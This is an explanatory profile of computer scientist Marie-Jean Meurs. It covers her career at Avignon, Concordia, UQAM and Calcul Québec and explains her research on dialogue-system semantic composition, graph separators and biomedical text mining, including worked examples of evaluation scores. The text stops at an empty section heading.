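# Marie-Jean Meurs: her path from speech and language research to a professorship at UQAM

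## Her career and the basic terms of her field

Marie-Jean Meurs is a computer scientist at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), a French-language public university. She works on machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. She applies it mostly to natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse or produce human language. Her projects have dealt with telephone dialogue systems, research papers on fungi, signs of depression in social media posts, legal questions and recognising speech with a Quebec accent. In 2020 she also became scientific director of Calcul Québec, which runs supercomputers for the province's researchers. She has since left that post.

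### Degrees and posts

Meurs holds a master's degree in mathematics and a doctorate in computer science, which she completed at Avignon, in southern France, in 2009. Her thesis concerns how a dialogue system can build the meaning of a whole utterance out of smaller pieces. An online bibliography titled *Marie-Jean Meurs* lists at least 66 papers by her between 2007 and 2025. The first two, both from 2007, are closer to mathematics and concern graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) and the links between them (edges).

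One of the two papers addresses the vertex separator problem. Given a graph, the task is to divide its vertices into three sets A, B and C so that no edge runs between A and B, neither A nor B exceeds a fixed size, and C is as small as possible. Removing C, the separator, disconnects A from B. For a chain of five points, with at most two allowed on each side, the answer is the middle point. Large graphs are much harder because each vertex can go into any of the three sets, so a graph of only 30 vertices has about 200 trillion possible assignments. The 2007 paper takes a polyhedral approach. Methods of this type treat every permitted division as a corner of a many-dimensional solid and describe the solid by linear inequalities, which allows an optimisation program to rule out huge numbers of divisions without trying each one. In 2011 Meurs co-published an exact algorithm for the problem, which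 guarantees the best answer.

The other 2007 paper applies graph decomposition to networks of technical terms, so she was combining mathematics and language work early in her career. She returned to vertex separation in 2017, this time to discover knowledge in graphs. *Marie-Jean Meurs*, her profile page at the UQAM research centre CIRST, still listed combinatorial optimisation among her interests in 2020, along with machine learning and NLP.

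After Avignon she moved to Montreal for a postdoctoral fellowship at Concordia University, where she worked on extracting facts from biology papers about fungal enzymes. *Marie-Jean Meurs*, a member page on Ontolog Forum, an online community devoted to formal vocabularies, lists her in Concordia's Semantic Software Lab. Her next known post is the professorship in UQAM's computer science department. It is unclear when she was appointed, but she was probably at UQAM by 2017, when she co-founded HumanIA, the university's group for humanistic and multidisciplinary research on AI.

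CIRST's profile of her, last updated on 24 January 2020, listed her as an assistant professor. On 8 June of that year, Calcul Québec (2020) introduced her as an associate professor, the middle of the three professorial ranks usual in North America. UQAM probably promoted her in the first half of 2020, or somewhat earlier if the CIRST profile was out of date. She was still an associate professor in late 2025.

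### Research affiliations

Besides her department, Meurs has belonged to two research units at UQAM and one at Concordia.

In January 2020 she was a member of LATECE. The acronym stands for a research laboratory on electronic commerce technologies, according to *Jean Privat*, UQAM's profile of a colleague in her department. Despite the name, LATECE's projects include monitoring forests under global change, managing surgical scrubs for operating rooms, designing an object-oriented programming language and analysing massive academic data. By late 2025 Meurs listed CIRST as her UQAM research unit and no longer mentioned LATECE, so her membership there has probably lapsed.

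Calcul Québec describes CIRST as Canada's main interdisciplinary cluster for research on the historical, social, political, philosophical and economic dimensions of science and technology. Meurs was a member by June 2020 and still was in late 2025.

The third unit is Concordia's Centre for Structural and Functional Genomics, where researchers study what genomes contain and what their genes do. Meurs kept this tie to her postdoctoral university after moving to UQAM. According to CIRST, in January 2020 she was a member of the genomics centre and an affiliate assistant professor in Concordia's department of computer science and software engineering. An affiliate title links a professor employed by another university to the department that grants it. Concordia later raised hers to affiliate associate professor, so the connection continued after her promotion at UQAM. It is less clear whether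 it is still active in 2026.

### Scientific director of Calcul Québec

Calcul Québec is a non-profit organisation whose members are universities and research centres. It provides supercomputers, technical support and training. Calcul Québec's *Who are we?* lists nearly 4,800 users in more than 1,100 research groups, and more than 40 staff across ten Quebec universities. Its 45 workshops drew more than 1,000 registrations in 2020–2021. A supercomputer here is a cluster of many ordinary processors. Some users run thousands of independent calculations at the same time. Others split one large problem among machines that exchange data as they work, so that a computation that would take several months on a desktop computer can finish in hours or days.

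*Clés pour une Infrastructure de recherche numérique (IRN) innovante* (Talon, Meurs and Ionescu, 2020) traces Calcul Québec's history back to 1992, when the Université de Sherbrooke set up a centre for parallel computing around an IBM machine. Two competing consortia of universities formed in 1999 and 2003, and Calcul Québec replaced both in 2011. It became an incorporated, independent body only in 2020, the year Meurs arrived.

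Calcul Québec's *Call for applications* invited professors to apply by 18 September 2019 for a two-year term beginning the following June. The early deadline was meant to allow a smooth handover from Pierre-Étienne Jacques, who had been director for three years. Meurs took office on 1 June 2020, and Calcul Québec noted that she was the first woman to head its scientific board. The job involves management as well as advice. Talon and colleagues explain that a scientific council of at least seven researchers permanently advises the board of directors and the executive director, while the scientific directorate takes part in daily decisions about organisation and direction. The council has since grown, and HEC Montréal counted 14 other members when Gilles Caporossi, a professor of decision sciences, joined it.

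There is only indirect evidence of why the board chose her. Calcul Québec praised her leadership in projects with researchers from different fields and pointed to her involvement in research data management and open-access publishing. Meurs said that the service had to become accessible to all disciplines, which was a practical problem for an organisation whose machines require users to program.

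In December 2020 she wrote a paper with Suzanne Talon, the executive director, and Victor Ionescu, the director of information systems, proposing ways to achieve this aim. They observe that students and researchers in the humanities and health sciences often have little interest in programming, and conclude that wider access depends on intuitive platforms and simpler ways to log in and run jobs. For medical and social-service data, which ordinary clusters may not protect well enough, they describe a secure cloud that Calcul Québec had been developing for more than a year with the Canadian Centre for Computational Genomics. Existing efforts in data management concentrated on a plan at the start of a project and a repository at the end, and they also want researchers to have help during the project. They give the examples of several people each downloading the same reference dataset into their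 own directories, and of a student graduating before anyone has arranged who will take over the files.

The three also argue that a service in French requires writers to rethink the material, not just translate it. They add that translators who question an English text often improve the original.

Meurs is no longer scientific director of Calcul Québec. Her two-year term was renewable for one year, and she seems to have stayed for at least part of that extra year. Calcul Québec's *In the media* still calls her scientific director in connection with a Radio-Canada interview of 29 July 2022, about two months after the first term would have ended. By 18 June 2025 Sébastien Lemieux held the post, and Calcul Québec's *Rorqual* (2025) quotes him as scientific director at the launch of a new supercomputer. If the original terms held, Meurs left by the end of May 2023, but the handover could have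 come at any time between the interview and the launch.

Her other post in research computing was national, and it lasted longer. On 24 September 2020, the New Digital Research Infrastructure Organization (NDRIO, 2020), now the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, announced that Meurs was one of the 22 members of its first Researcher Council, chosen from 137 candidates. The council advises the organisation's board on researchers' needs for computing, software and data services, and helps its management prioritise those needs when resources are limited. The December 2020 paper was addressed to the same organisation, so within a few months Meurs was advising it both as a council member and as an officer of a regional provider. The Alliance later reported that she had served on the council since its start and that a second vice-chair would join her in January 2025. NDRIO had set a limit of two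 terms of up to three years each. If that limit still applies, her time on the council ended in autumn 2026.

### How researchers train and score a language system

In much of Meurs's research, as is common in NLP, people label examples, a program learns from them, and the researchers compare its answers with labels it has not seen.

An annotated corpus is a collection of texts or recordings labelled with the answers that a system should give. For a hotel booking service, annotators might mark every phrase in call transcripts that names a date, a town or a price. Researchers usually divide the corpus into a training part, from which the system learns, and a test part, which they withhold until the end so that a system cannot score well just by memorising its examples. The labels on the test part, known as the reference, are treated as correct in scoring. Because these labels are human judgements,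 on which careful annotators can disagree, a system can lose points for an answer that many people would accept.

A classifier is a program that assigns an item to one of several classes, usually after learning from labelled examples. Three of Meurs's papers from 2020 concern the classification of recipes, and a simple recipe classifier could sort them into starters, main courses and desserts. Many tasks that look different can also be treated as classification. For example, a program can find dates in a transcript by classifying each phrase as "date" or "not a date".

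Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is the simplest score, but it misleads when the thing to find is rare. If 90 of the 1,000 phrases in a test corpus are dates, a program that never marks anything is right about the other 910, so it reaches an accuracy of 91 percent without finding a single date. Researchers therefore use precision, the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that it finds.

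If a system marks 100 phrases in this corpus as dates and 75 of them are correct, it has made 25 false identifications and missed 15 of the 90 real dates.

- Precision = 75 / 100 = 0.75
- Recall = 75 / 90 ≈ 0.83

The F-measure combines the two in one number. It is their harmonic mean:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The formula simplifies to twice the number of correct answers, divided by the number of phrases marked plus the number of phrases in the reference. Here that is 150 / 190, or 0.79.

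The ordinary average of 0.75 and 0.83 is also 0.79, so the choice of mean makes no visible difference here, but it matters when precision and recall are far apart. If a system marks only one phrase and gets it right, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/90, or about 0.01. The ordinary average of the two is 0.51. The harmonic mean is 0.02, which is a fairer score for a program that missed 89 of 90 dates.

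Most classifiers can trade precision for recall, or the reverse. They compute a score for each phrase and mark those above a threshold that researchers can adjust. With a stricter threshold, the system in the example might mark only 60 phrases, 54 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.60. With a looser one, it might mark 150 phrases, 84 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.93. The two settings have similar F-measures, 0.72 and 0.70, but suit different uses. Someone who checks every result by hand may accept many false alarms to miss fewer dates, while a booking system that acts on its results immediately needs high precision.

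Scores also depend on what counts as a correct answer. If the reference marks "the third of May" and the system marks "third of May", a strict scorer records both a false identification and a miss, while a lenient one records a success. Two F-measures are comparable only if they come from the same test corpus and scoring rule.

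## Doctoral research at Avignon: how a dialogue system builds meaning

Meurs's doctoral research concerns spoken language understanding, the step in a telephone dialogue system that turns recognised words into a representation of what the caller wants. This step comes between speech recognition, which converts sound into text, and the dialogue manager, the program that selects the next action, such as asking for a date or proposing a hotel.

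When she began in 2006, most understanding modules produced a flat list of concepts. Meurs, Duvert and colleagues (2008), in *Annotation en Frames Sémantiques du corpus de dialogue MEDIA*, give the example of a caller who says "Je voudrais réserver une chambre pour deux nuits à Marseille" (I would like to book a room for two nights in Marseille). Concept labelling divides the request into four pieces:

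| Words | Concept | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Je voudrais réserver | order | reservation |
| une chambre | number of rooms | 1 |
| pour deux nuits | number of nights | 2 |
| à Marseille | town | Marseille |

The table does not show how the pieces relate. A human reader assumes that the hotel is in Marseille and that the two nights apply to the room, but neither fact is in the table. This hardly matters for a service that only fills in a form, such as a timetable enquiry, but it becomes a problem when callers negotiate or make several requests at once. If someone wants one room in Marseille and two in Lyon, the table contains two towns and two numbers, and only their order suggests which belong together.

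Semantic composition, the subject of Meurs's thesis, is the further step of joining small pieces of meaning into one structure for the whole utterance.

### Supervisors and collaborators

Meurs defended her doctoral thesis on 10 December 2009. Its title, given in Fabrice Lefèvre's academic CV, *Notice personnelle*, translates as "A Bayesian stochastic approach to semantic composition for speech understanding modules in human–machine dialogue systems". Lefèvre supervised the thesis with Renato De Mori, a professor at Avignon, and puts his own share at 80 percent. The day before Meurs's defence, Lefèvre had defended his habilitation, the French qualification for directing research, with De Mori as his mentor. The European Union funded Meurs's doctorate through the LUNA research project.

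Frédéric Béchet and Frédéric Duvert, also members of the Avignon computer science laboratory, worked on the semantic annotation with her. Béchet had defended a habilitation there on speech understanding, *Modèles numériques pour la compréhension automatique de la parole* (2007), also under De Mori. Duvert wrote his thesis on composition, *Composition sémantique pour la langue orale* (2010).

Before the method in the title, the group first used Markov logic networks, according to Lefèvre. These networks combine logical rules with probabilities. The group then turned to a two-step method that predicts small branches of meaning and then connects them using information from the whole sentence.

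### Frames for hotel bookings

A semantic frame describes a type of situation, such as a reservation, using named roles called frame elements. The frame RESERVE, for example, has an element for the thing the caller wants to reserve. Another frame can fill that role, so a complete request forms a tree of nested frames.

Meurs worked with MEDIA, a corpus of 1,257 French dialogues about tourist information and hotel bookings. The callers spoke to a human operator who simulated an automated telephone service. The corpus has about 70 hours of speech from 250 people. Two annotators had already labelled it by hand with 83 basic concepts, and their agreement was always above 80 percent.

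This annotation had some structure because it included 19 specifiers, which are tags that attach a concept to a larger object. In the Marseille request, the town has the specifier "hotel", so a program could recover part of the structure from the existing labels. Frames could also represent situations that no word in the request names.

FrameNet, an existing set of frames for English, had more than 825 frames at the time. The only French equivalent had been projected automatically from the English, and Meurs and colleagues decided against using it. They thought FrameNet's frames might be too generic for a dialogue system and that a small set made for hotel booking would cause less confusion, so they defined 21 frames with 86 elements. Most of the frames corresponded to ones in FrameNet, but the group gave up some of the easy sharing and comparison that had attracted them to it.

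Labelling one turn, meaning a speaker's uninterrupted contribution, took four to five minutes by hand. At that rate, labelling the corpus's 15,000 caller turns would have taken at least 1,000 hours. One annotator labelled 463 turns, and the group wrote a rule-based program to label the training data.

The program first matches words and concepts against patterns. "Paris", for instance, triggers the element location_town. It then applies logical rules that create, change, delete or connect frames. For example, when a request contains the frames RESERVE, HOTEL and LOCATION with suitable concepts, one rule creates a fourth frame, LODGING, places the hotel and the location in its roles, and makes LODGING the thing to reserve.

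On 100 randomly chosen turns that two experts checked, the program had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.85, for an F-measure of 0.90, so it missed more items than it wrongly added. The group increased the number of rules from about 30 in 2008 to about 70 in 2009. *Learning Bayesian Networks for Semantic Frame Composition in a Spoken Dialog System* (Meurs, Lefèvre and de Mori, 2009) reports an F-measure of 0.95 for frames on 225 turns annotated by hand.

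Although the rules worked well, Meurs also used a statistical model, which learned from the rules' output and could inherit their mistakes. She and her colleagues say the two approaches do not compete, because the model can supply several candidate trees with a confidence score for each, while the rules supply only one. Having several scored candidates is useful to a dialogue manager when the recogniser may have misheard the caller.

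### Cutting the tree into fragments

Meurs and Lefèvre (2010), in *Processus de décision à base de SVM pour la composition d’arbres*, use the request "réserver un hôtel à Paris" (book a hotel in Paris) to explain the method. Its full meaning is this tree, with frames in capitals and frame elements in lower case:

```
RESERVE
  reserve_theme: LODGING
    lodging_hotel: HOTEL
    lodging_location: LOCATION
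      location_town
```

A model that reads from left to right cannot easily predict a tree, so the training program first splits each tree into branches. Each node belongs to one of the request's basic concepts or to none. In this example, one concept covers the reservation and the hotel, and another covers the town. LODGING belongs to neither because no word names it.

The program starts at a leaf and climbs towards the root for as long as the nodes have the same concept or no concept. From HOTEL it can climb all the way to RESERVE. From location_town it gets as far as LODGING and then stops, because the next node up, reserve_theme, belongs to the other concept. The result is two fragments:

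- HOTEL – lodging_hotel – LODGING – reserve_theme – RESERVE
- location_town – LOCATION – lodging_location – LODGING

The cut has duplicated LODGING and separated one of the copies from the reservation.

### Predicting the fragments

For a new request, the system has the words and the concepts and must predict the fragments. Meurs used a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model for sequences in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. Meurs (2010), in *Approche bayésienne de la composition sémantique dans les systèmes de dialogue oral*, a seminar she gave in Geneva, summarises it in one formula:

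P(W, C, F) = P(W | C, F) × P(C | F) × P(F)

W is the sequence of words, C the sequence of concepts and F the sequence of frame fragments. P(F) is the probability of the fragments before the system looks at the request, P(C | F) is the probability of the concepts given the fragments, and P(W | C, F) is the probability of the exact words given both. The system looks for the F that maximizes the product of these three probabilities.

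In an invented example, one candidate has the values 0.01, 0.30 and 0.02, in the order of the formula, and a second has 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. The products are 0.00006 and 0.00001, so the system chooses the first candidate. Its fragments are less common in general, but they fit the concepts much better.

Training is simple because the annotated corpus includes all three sequences, and the program can estimate the probabilities by counting. Many combinations are rare or absent in the corpus, so the program estimates their probabilities from less specific combinations.

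Meurs and colleagues compared three versions of the network. One treated a frame and its elements as a single label, one predicted them jointly as two variables, and one predicted the frames first and then the elements. On the 225 turns, with correct words and concepts, their F-measures for frames were 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91. The group preferred the last version, mostly because it needed less computation. In the seminar results, which came from a larger test set, the single-label version did best. Meurs attributed this to the structure and size of her frame set, so the result might not hold in a larger domain.

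All three versions share a weakness. To keep the calculation manageable, the model estimates P(F) as a chain in which each fragment depends only on the one before it:

P(F) ≈ P(f₁) × P(f₂ | f₁) × P(f₃ | f₂) × …

If a caller mentions a hotel, then a price, then a swimming pool and finally a town, the link between the hotel and the town spans several fragments, and the chain has no term for that link. The output is also a row of separate branches. For the Paris request, it contains two LODGING frames and doesn't indicate whether the caller means one lodging or two.

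### Two ways to rejoin the fragments

Rebuilding the tree requires two kinds of operation. Identification merges two copies of the same object and attaches everything below the deleted copy to the remaining one. Linking connects a frame to a frame element in a different fragment. For the Paris request, merging the two LODGING frames is enough to restore the original tree.

In 2009 the group did this with handwritten rules. The 2010 paper compares two automatic methods. The first, strong connection, performs every merge and link that the ontology (the group's list of frames, elements and permitted relations) allows, without using the caller's words. This works for short requests, but if a caller wants one hotel in Paris and another in Lyon, the method may merge the two lodgings into one.

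The second method uses support vector machines, which treat each example as a point in a many-dimensional space and find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Meurs and Lefèvre trained one classifier for each operation. To train the one that merges two LODGING frames, for example, they would collect all training requests whose fragments contain the pair. Requests in which the cutting program had duplicated LODGING are positive examples, and the others are negative. Each point's coordinates record the request's words, three-word sequences, concepts, frames and frame elements, so the decision can depend on what the caller said.

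The system had 74 classifiers, 18 for merges and 56 for links. For a new request, it ran only the classifiers whose two objects were present and carried out the operations they accepted.

### Results on long requests and recognised speech

The test set had 3,005 caller turns, averaging 5.5 frames or frame elements each. Meurs and Lefèvre also reported separate scores for the 223 turns with more than ten concept segments, which averaged 24.2. They tested three kinds of input: words and concepts from human annotators, human transcripts with automatic concepts, and fully automatic recognition and labelling. Each cell below gives the F-measure for strong connection, then for the classifiers.

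| Input | Frames, all turns | Frames, 223 longest | Links, all turns | Links, 223 longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human words and concepts | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.66 / 0.61 |
| Human words, automatic concepts | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| Automatic words and concepts | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.59 / 0.57 |

The classifiers were slightly better at identifying frames, and their advantage grew on long requests. But they were worse at identifying links, even though the method's purpose is to make connections. The paper's abstract mentions only the improvement in frames. Meurs and Lefèvre attribute the close overall scores to the narrow domain, because permitted connections in hotel bookings are almost always correct, so a method that accepts all of them makes few mistakes.

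The link scores are not exactly comparable because they count only links between frames and elements that the system has already identified correctly. A method that finds more of the difficult frames may therefore be scored on harder links. Still, the fall from 0.88 to 0.66 with strong connection shows that long requests remained hard, even with perfect words and concepts.

With strong connection, automatic concept labelling lowered the frame score on the full test set by only 0.01, but adding speech recognition lowered it by another 0.09. The recogniser's word error rate was 27 percent, and these errors raised the concept error rate from 10.6 to 24.3 percent. The 2009 paper gives a word error rate of 14.8 percent but the same 24.3 percent for concepts, so one of the word figures may be wrong.

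Meurs's June 2010 seminar describes a different experiment, with 105 classifiers and a word error rate of 31.4 percent, so its scores are not directly comparable. The two methods tied on frames for all three kinds of input, but the seminar's breakdown shows that they made different errors. With human words and concepts, strong connection lost 59 of the 299 FACILITY frames, which describe hotel amenities, while the classifiers lost only five. Callers often want more than one amenity, and strong connection had probably merged some that should have stayed separate. The classifiers left 97 surplus HOTEL frames, compared with five for strong connection, probably because they rejected merges that were needed.

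None of these experiments measured whether callers got better service. Meurs left integration into a complete dialogue system for future work. She listed the need for a training corpus and the cost of implementation as limits. Another of Lefèvre's doctoral students, Florian Pinault, worked on a dialogue manager that could use composed frames. Pinault (2011) argued that commercial systems forced callers to follow the designer's logic, partly because these systems stored the state of a conversation in preset forms.

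The scores are now mainly of historical interest because neural networks trained first on large collections of text or speech, and then on a particular task, have replaced pipelines of this kind in most language research.

### The vertex separator problem

Meurs also continued the mathematical work she had begun in 2007 on splitting a graph by removing as few vertices as possible. The number that must be removed depends on how many vertices each side may contain. For example, in a three-by-three grid where each vertex is linked to its neighbours above, below, left and right, removing two is enough if a side may contain up to six, because removing a corner's two neighbours cuts it off from the other six vertices. If a side may contain only four, at least three vertices must be removed, such as the middle column.

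The problem can be written as an integer program, which is a set of linear inequalities over whole numbers. For each vertex v, let a(v) be 1 if v goes into side A and 0 otherwise, and define b(v) in the same way for side B. The aim is to maximise the total of all a(v) and b(v), which leaves as few vertices as possible for the separator. The conditions are:

- a(v) + b(v) ≤ 1 for every vertex, so that none is on both sides
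- a(u) + b(v) ≤ 1 and a(v) + b(u) ≤ 1 for every edge between u and v, so that no edge joins A to B
- the a(v) add up to no more than the size limit, and so do the b(v)

To guarantee the best answer, Meurs's 2011 algorithm must rule out every separator smaller than the one it finds.

Her 2017 paper applied vertex separation to knowledge discovery, the search for useful patterns in data. In a network of co-authors, for example, a small separator could be the few people who connect two otherwise separate communities. The MaRDI portal, an online index of mathematical research, lists the paper under August 2020, which is probably when it entered the catalogue.

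## Postdoctoral research at Concordia: extracting facts from biology papers

At Concordia, Meurs switched from analyzing telephone calls to analyzing research papers about fungal enzymes. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and fungi use them to digest dead plants.

Biologists wanted these enzymes for making fuel. Straw, wood and other plant waste consist mostly of lignocellulose, which contains long chains of sugars. A factory could ferment these sugars into biofuel if it could separate them cheaply. Fungi cannot absorb the chains, so they release enzymes that cut them outside the cell. A factory needs a mixture of such enzymes, and its chemists must know which chains each enzyme cuts and at what temperature and acidity it works best to choose the right ones.

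These facts are scattered over thousands of papers. Meurs, Murphy and colleagues (2012) reported in *Semantic text mining support for lignocellulose research* that PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, had more than 19 million entries. In biocuration, experts read such papers and enter checked facts in a database. They start with triage, which means deciding which papers are worth reading in full. Text mining, the extraction of specified facts from large numbers of documents, helps later, when a curator has chosen a paper and needs the enzyme's name, source and properties. Meurs worked first on fact extraction and then on triage.

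### The Concordia team

According to the 2012 paper's contribution statement, Meurs implemented the system, built its ontology (a formal description of the types of facts and their relations), took part in curation and evaluation, and drafted the paper.

Adrian Tsang, a biologist who directed the Centre for Structural and Functional Genomics, conceived the study and led the project. Justin Powlowski, a biochemist, checked the curated facts and advised on fungal enzymes. René Witte, head of the Semantic Software Lab, helped define the approach and contributed to the software that displays the results. Greg Butler, who led the bioinformatics group, also helped define the approach and worked on its use in fungal genomics. Caitlin Murphy and Ingo Morgenstern did the curation and helped design the ontology. Genome Canada and Génome Québec paid for the work.

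### How the system processes a paper

The system, which the group later called mycoMINE, looks for 15 types of information. About half are names of things such as enzymes, genes and organisms. The rest are whole sentences about properties or laboratory conditions. One of the group's examples is a 2004 paper about an enzyme from the fungus *Mucor circinelloides*.

The program first separates letters that typesetters often join into one character, such as "f" and "i", because the joined character would prevent "purified" from matching the same word in a list. It then splits the text into words, numbers and punctuation marks, groups these into sentences, and labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Most of these steps use standard components of GATE, a text-processing toolkit from the University of Sheffield.

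The system recognises organisms with OrganismTagger, a program that Witte had developed with other researchers. The program combines rules with machine learning and takes organism names from the Taxonomy database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). It also converts different forms of a name to the scientific one.

Enzymes are harder because biologists often ignore the official names. The system looks for words that end in "-ase" or "-ases", as most enzyme names do, and compares the text with lists from BRENDA, a large enzyme database.

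Authors also invent abbreviations. The 2004 paper introduces "endoglucanase (EG)" and then uses only "EG", which BRENDA did not list. Grammar rules detect the definition and link later uses of "EG" to the full name, but only within that paper, since "EG" may mean something else in another.

Next, the system uses rules and lists of typical words to mark sentences about acidity (pH) and temperature. It keeps the whole sentence because a number alone doesn't show whether the enzyme works well at that pH or temperature. In the 2004 paper, for example, the enzyme was most active at 55°C and had 29 percent of its maximum activity at 70°C.

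The system then links names to outside databases. It gives an enzyme its recommended name, a link to its BRENDA page and its EC number (a standard code for the reaction the enzyme speeds up). It links an organism to its NCBI entry. Curators can see the results in Firefox through a plug-in, so they don't have to copy the paper into another program. The system also stores what it finds in the ontology, which lets researchers search for combinations of facts.

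### The test on ten papers

Four biologists each annotated ten full papers, and the group compared the system's output with the resulting reference. It scored matches both strictly and leniently. Each cell below gives precision, recall and F-measure.

| Type | Number in the reference | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | 1,493 | 0.64 / 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.91 / 0.82 |
| Organisms | 984 | 0.86 / 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.91 / 0.91 |
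| pH sentences | 110 | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.96 / 0.98 |
| Temperature sentences | 115 | 0.66 / 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.93 / 0.91 |

For pH and temperature, the gap between strict and lenient scores comes from sentence-splitting errors. If the program ends a sentence too early, for example at the full stop in "sp.", it may mark the right passage with the wrong boundaries. This is a minor problem for a curator, who can see the surrounding text, so the lenient score is a better guide to the system's usefulness here.

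OrganismTagger had reached precision of at least 95 percent and recall of at least 94 percent on other test sets, so Meurs and colleagues examined why it did worse on theirs. The program marked "bovine" as an organism in "bovine serum albumin", a protein from cow's blood that laboratories use as a standard when measuring protein. This is defensible, but the annotators treated the phrase as the name of a substance. They also marked general expressions such as "cellulolytic fungi", which OrganismTagger was not designed to find, and misspelled names that did not match the NCBI list. Some of the difference in scores therefore reflects disagreement about what counts as an organism mention.

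Abbreviations and acronyms made up 92 percent of the enzyme names the system missed. An invented abbreviation is missing from outside lists and usually lacks the "-ase" ending, so the system depends on finding its definition. If it misses the definition, it will probably miss every later use too, so one failure can count as dozens of errors.

But false identifications were more common than misses. Even with lenient scoring, precision was 0.75, so one in four of the marked enzyme names was wrong. That is about 450 false identifications, compared with about 130 misses.

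Ten papers contain enough names to show which kinds of error are common. They are too few to show how the scores would vary with other authors, journals or enzyme families, because the style and abbreviations are the same throughout a paper. The group planned to annotate 50 papers. It scored only four of the 15 types of information, and finding a sentence about pH is easier than extracting the right value from it.

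Another reason for caution is that the group gave annotators papers the system had already marked, which saves time but may lead people to accept its suggestions. Agreement between the two most experienced annotators was a little over 80 percent, so the reference annotations themselves involved some difficult judgements.

### Whether the tools saved time

High scores do not guarantee that a tool helps its users. The group had tested this a year earlier, and Meurs, Murphy and colleagues (2011), in *Towards Evaluating the Impact of Semantic Support for Curating the Fungus Scientific Literature*, reported these times per paper:

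| Task | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to curate a paper | 2–3 minutes | 1–2 minutes |
| Extracting facts for the database | 30–45 minutes | 20–30 minutes |
| Annotating a full paper for the test corpus | 90 minutes | 56 minutes |

A simpler version of the system reduced annotation time to 65 minutes, so most of the saving came from basic help such as word lists. By then the curators had selected about 600 papers. Saving 10 to 15 minutes on each would total 100 to 150 hours.

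The evidence is weak, however. The annotation times come from only four papers without help, three with the simpler version and three with the full one, and some papers may have been easier. For the other two tasks, the group compared earlier work with later work, when the curators also had more practice. The group did not measure whether the facts they entered were as accurate as before. The 2012 paper left a fuller study of the system's effect on research to future work.

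### Learning which papers to select

Meurs then worked on triage with Hayda Almeida and Leila Kosseim, both in Concordia's computer science department, and with Butler and Tsang. Their program, mycoSORT, predicts from a paper's title and abstract whether a curator would select it. They trained and tested it on 7,583 PubMed entries that curators had already sorted (Almeida, Meurs and colleagues, 2014, *Machine Learning for Biomedical Literature Triage*).

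Only 749 of these entries, or 10 percent, were relevant. This imbalance biases a classifier toward rejecting nearly everything, because doing so gives high accuracy. To counter this, the group removed irrelevant papers at random from the training data. It made nine training sets, ranging from 90 to 50 percent irrelevant papers in steps of five points. The test set kept the natural proportions, with about 150 relevant papers among 1,550.

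The group compared four ways of describing a paper to the classifier:

- the 22 types of information that mycoMINE could mark in these abstracts, such as "enzyme" or "fungus"
- the same types, with EC numbers
- all the words in the title and abstract
- the types and EC numbers, with the words that mycoMINE had marked

It also compared three learning algorithms. Naive Bayes estimates how strongly each feature points to a relevant paper and combines the estimates as if the features were independent. Support vector machines are the widest-margin classifiers Meurs had used in her doctoral research. Logistic Model Trees divide the papers into groups through a series of tests on their features, then use a weighted sum of features in each group to calculate the probability that a paper is relevant. Combining the three algorithms with nine training sets and four descriptions produced 108 models.

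Since a missed paper may never reach the database, the group also used the F-2 score, which gives recall more weight than precision:

F-2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The table compares three of the models, all using the fourth description.

| Algorithm | Irrelevant papers in training | Precision | Recall | F-measure | F-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic Model Trees | 80% | 0.552 | 0.600 | 0.575 | 0.59 |
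| Logistic Model Trees | 50% | 0.361 | 0.847 | 0.506 | 0.67 |
| Support vector machine | 90% | 0.867 | 0.087 | 0.158 | 0.11 |

The first row has the best F-measure of all 108 models and the second has the best F-2. The model in the second row would be more useful to a curator who wants a nearly complete collection. It selected about 350 of the 1,550 test papers and found 127 of the 150 relevant ones. The curator would read less than a quarter of the abstracts but miss 23 relevant papers. The third row shows the effect of imbalance, as the support vector machine found only 13 relevant papers.

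Almeida and colleagues concluded that mycoMINE's annotations help with triage, but the annotations had only a small advantage over plain words. Using all the words, the best F-measure was 0.570 and the best F-2 was 0.65. With 150 relevant papers in the test, differences this small could be due to chance. The clearer benefit was a smaller model, with at most 8,931 features instead of up to 20,729.

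The approach also worked outside fungal biology. Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that supports research with companies, lists a project under Tsang to select papers about HIV, with eHealth in Motion and Dataparc Communications as partners. A PubMed search for "HIV" returned almost 300,000 entries at the time. *Supporting HIV literature screening with data sampling and supervised learning* (2015), by the same researchers, Kosseim, Almeida and colleagues, probably came out of this project. It compared 105 models for choosing papers for systematic reviews. Logistic Model Trees with fairly balanced training data again did best. This time the features were the words of the abstract and the standard medical subject headings that PubMed attaches to papers.

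DisTriage, a more recent triage program, uses a language model trained first on biomedical text and then on examples of relevant and irrelevant papers. Every week, it sends a ranked list of papers to the curators of DisProt, a database of proteins that lack a stable three-dimensional shape (Nugnes, Bouhraoua and colleagues, 2025, *DisProt in 2026*). The team needed only 500 labelled papers, to which it added random papers as further examples of irrelevant papers. Where possible, the model uses a paper's full text, up to a maximum length, while mycoSORT used only the title and abstract.

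In a manual check, 7 of DisTriage's top 10 papers were relevant (70 percent), as were 13 of the top 20 (65 percent) and 27 of the top 50 (54 percent). These precision figures are not comparable with mycoSORT's, because the subject and task are different and the check did not measure how many relevant papers the list left out, but they suggest that triage still needs a human reader. Nugnes and colleagues also record the papers that curators reject so that the model can learn from them, as the Concordia group had done with its 6,834 rejected papers.

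### The mycoCLAP database

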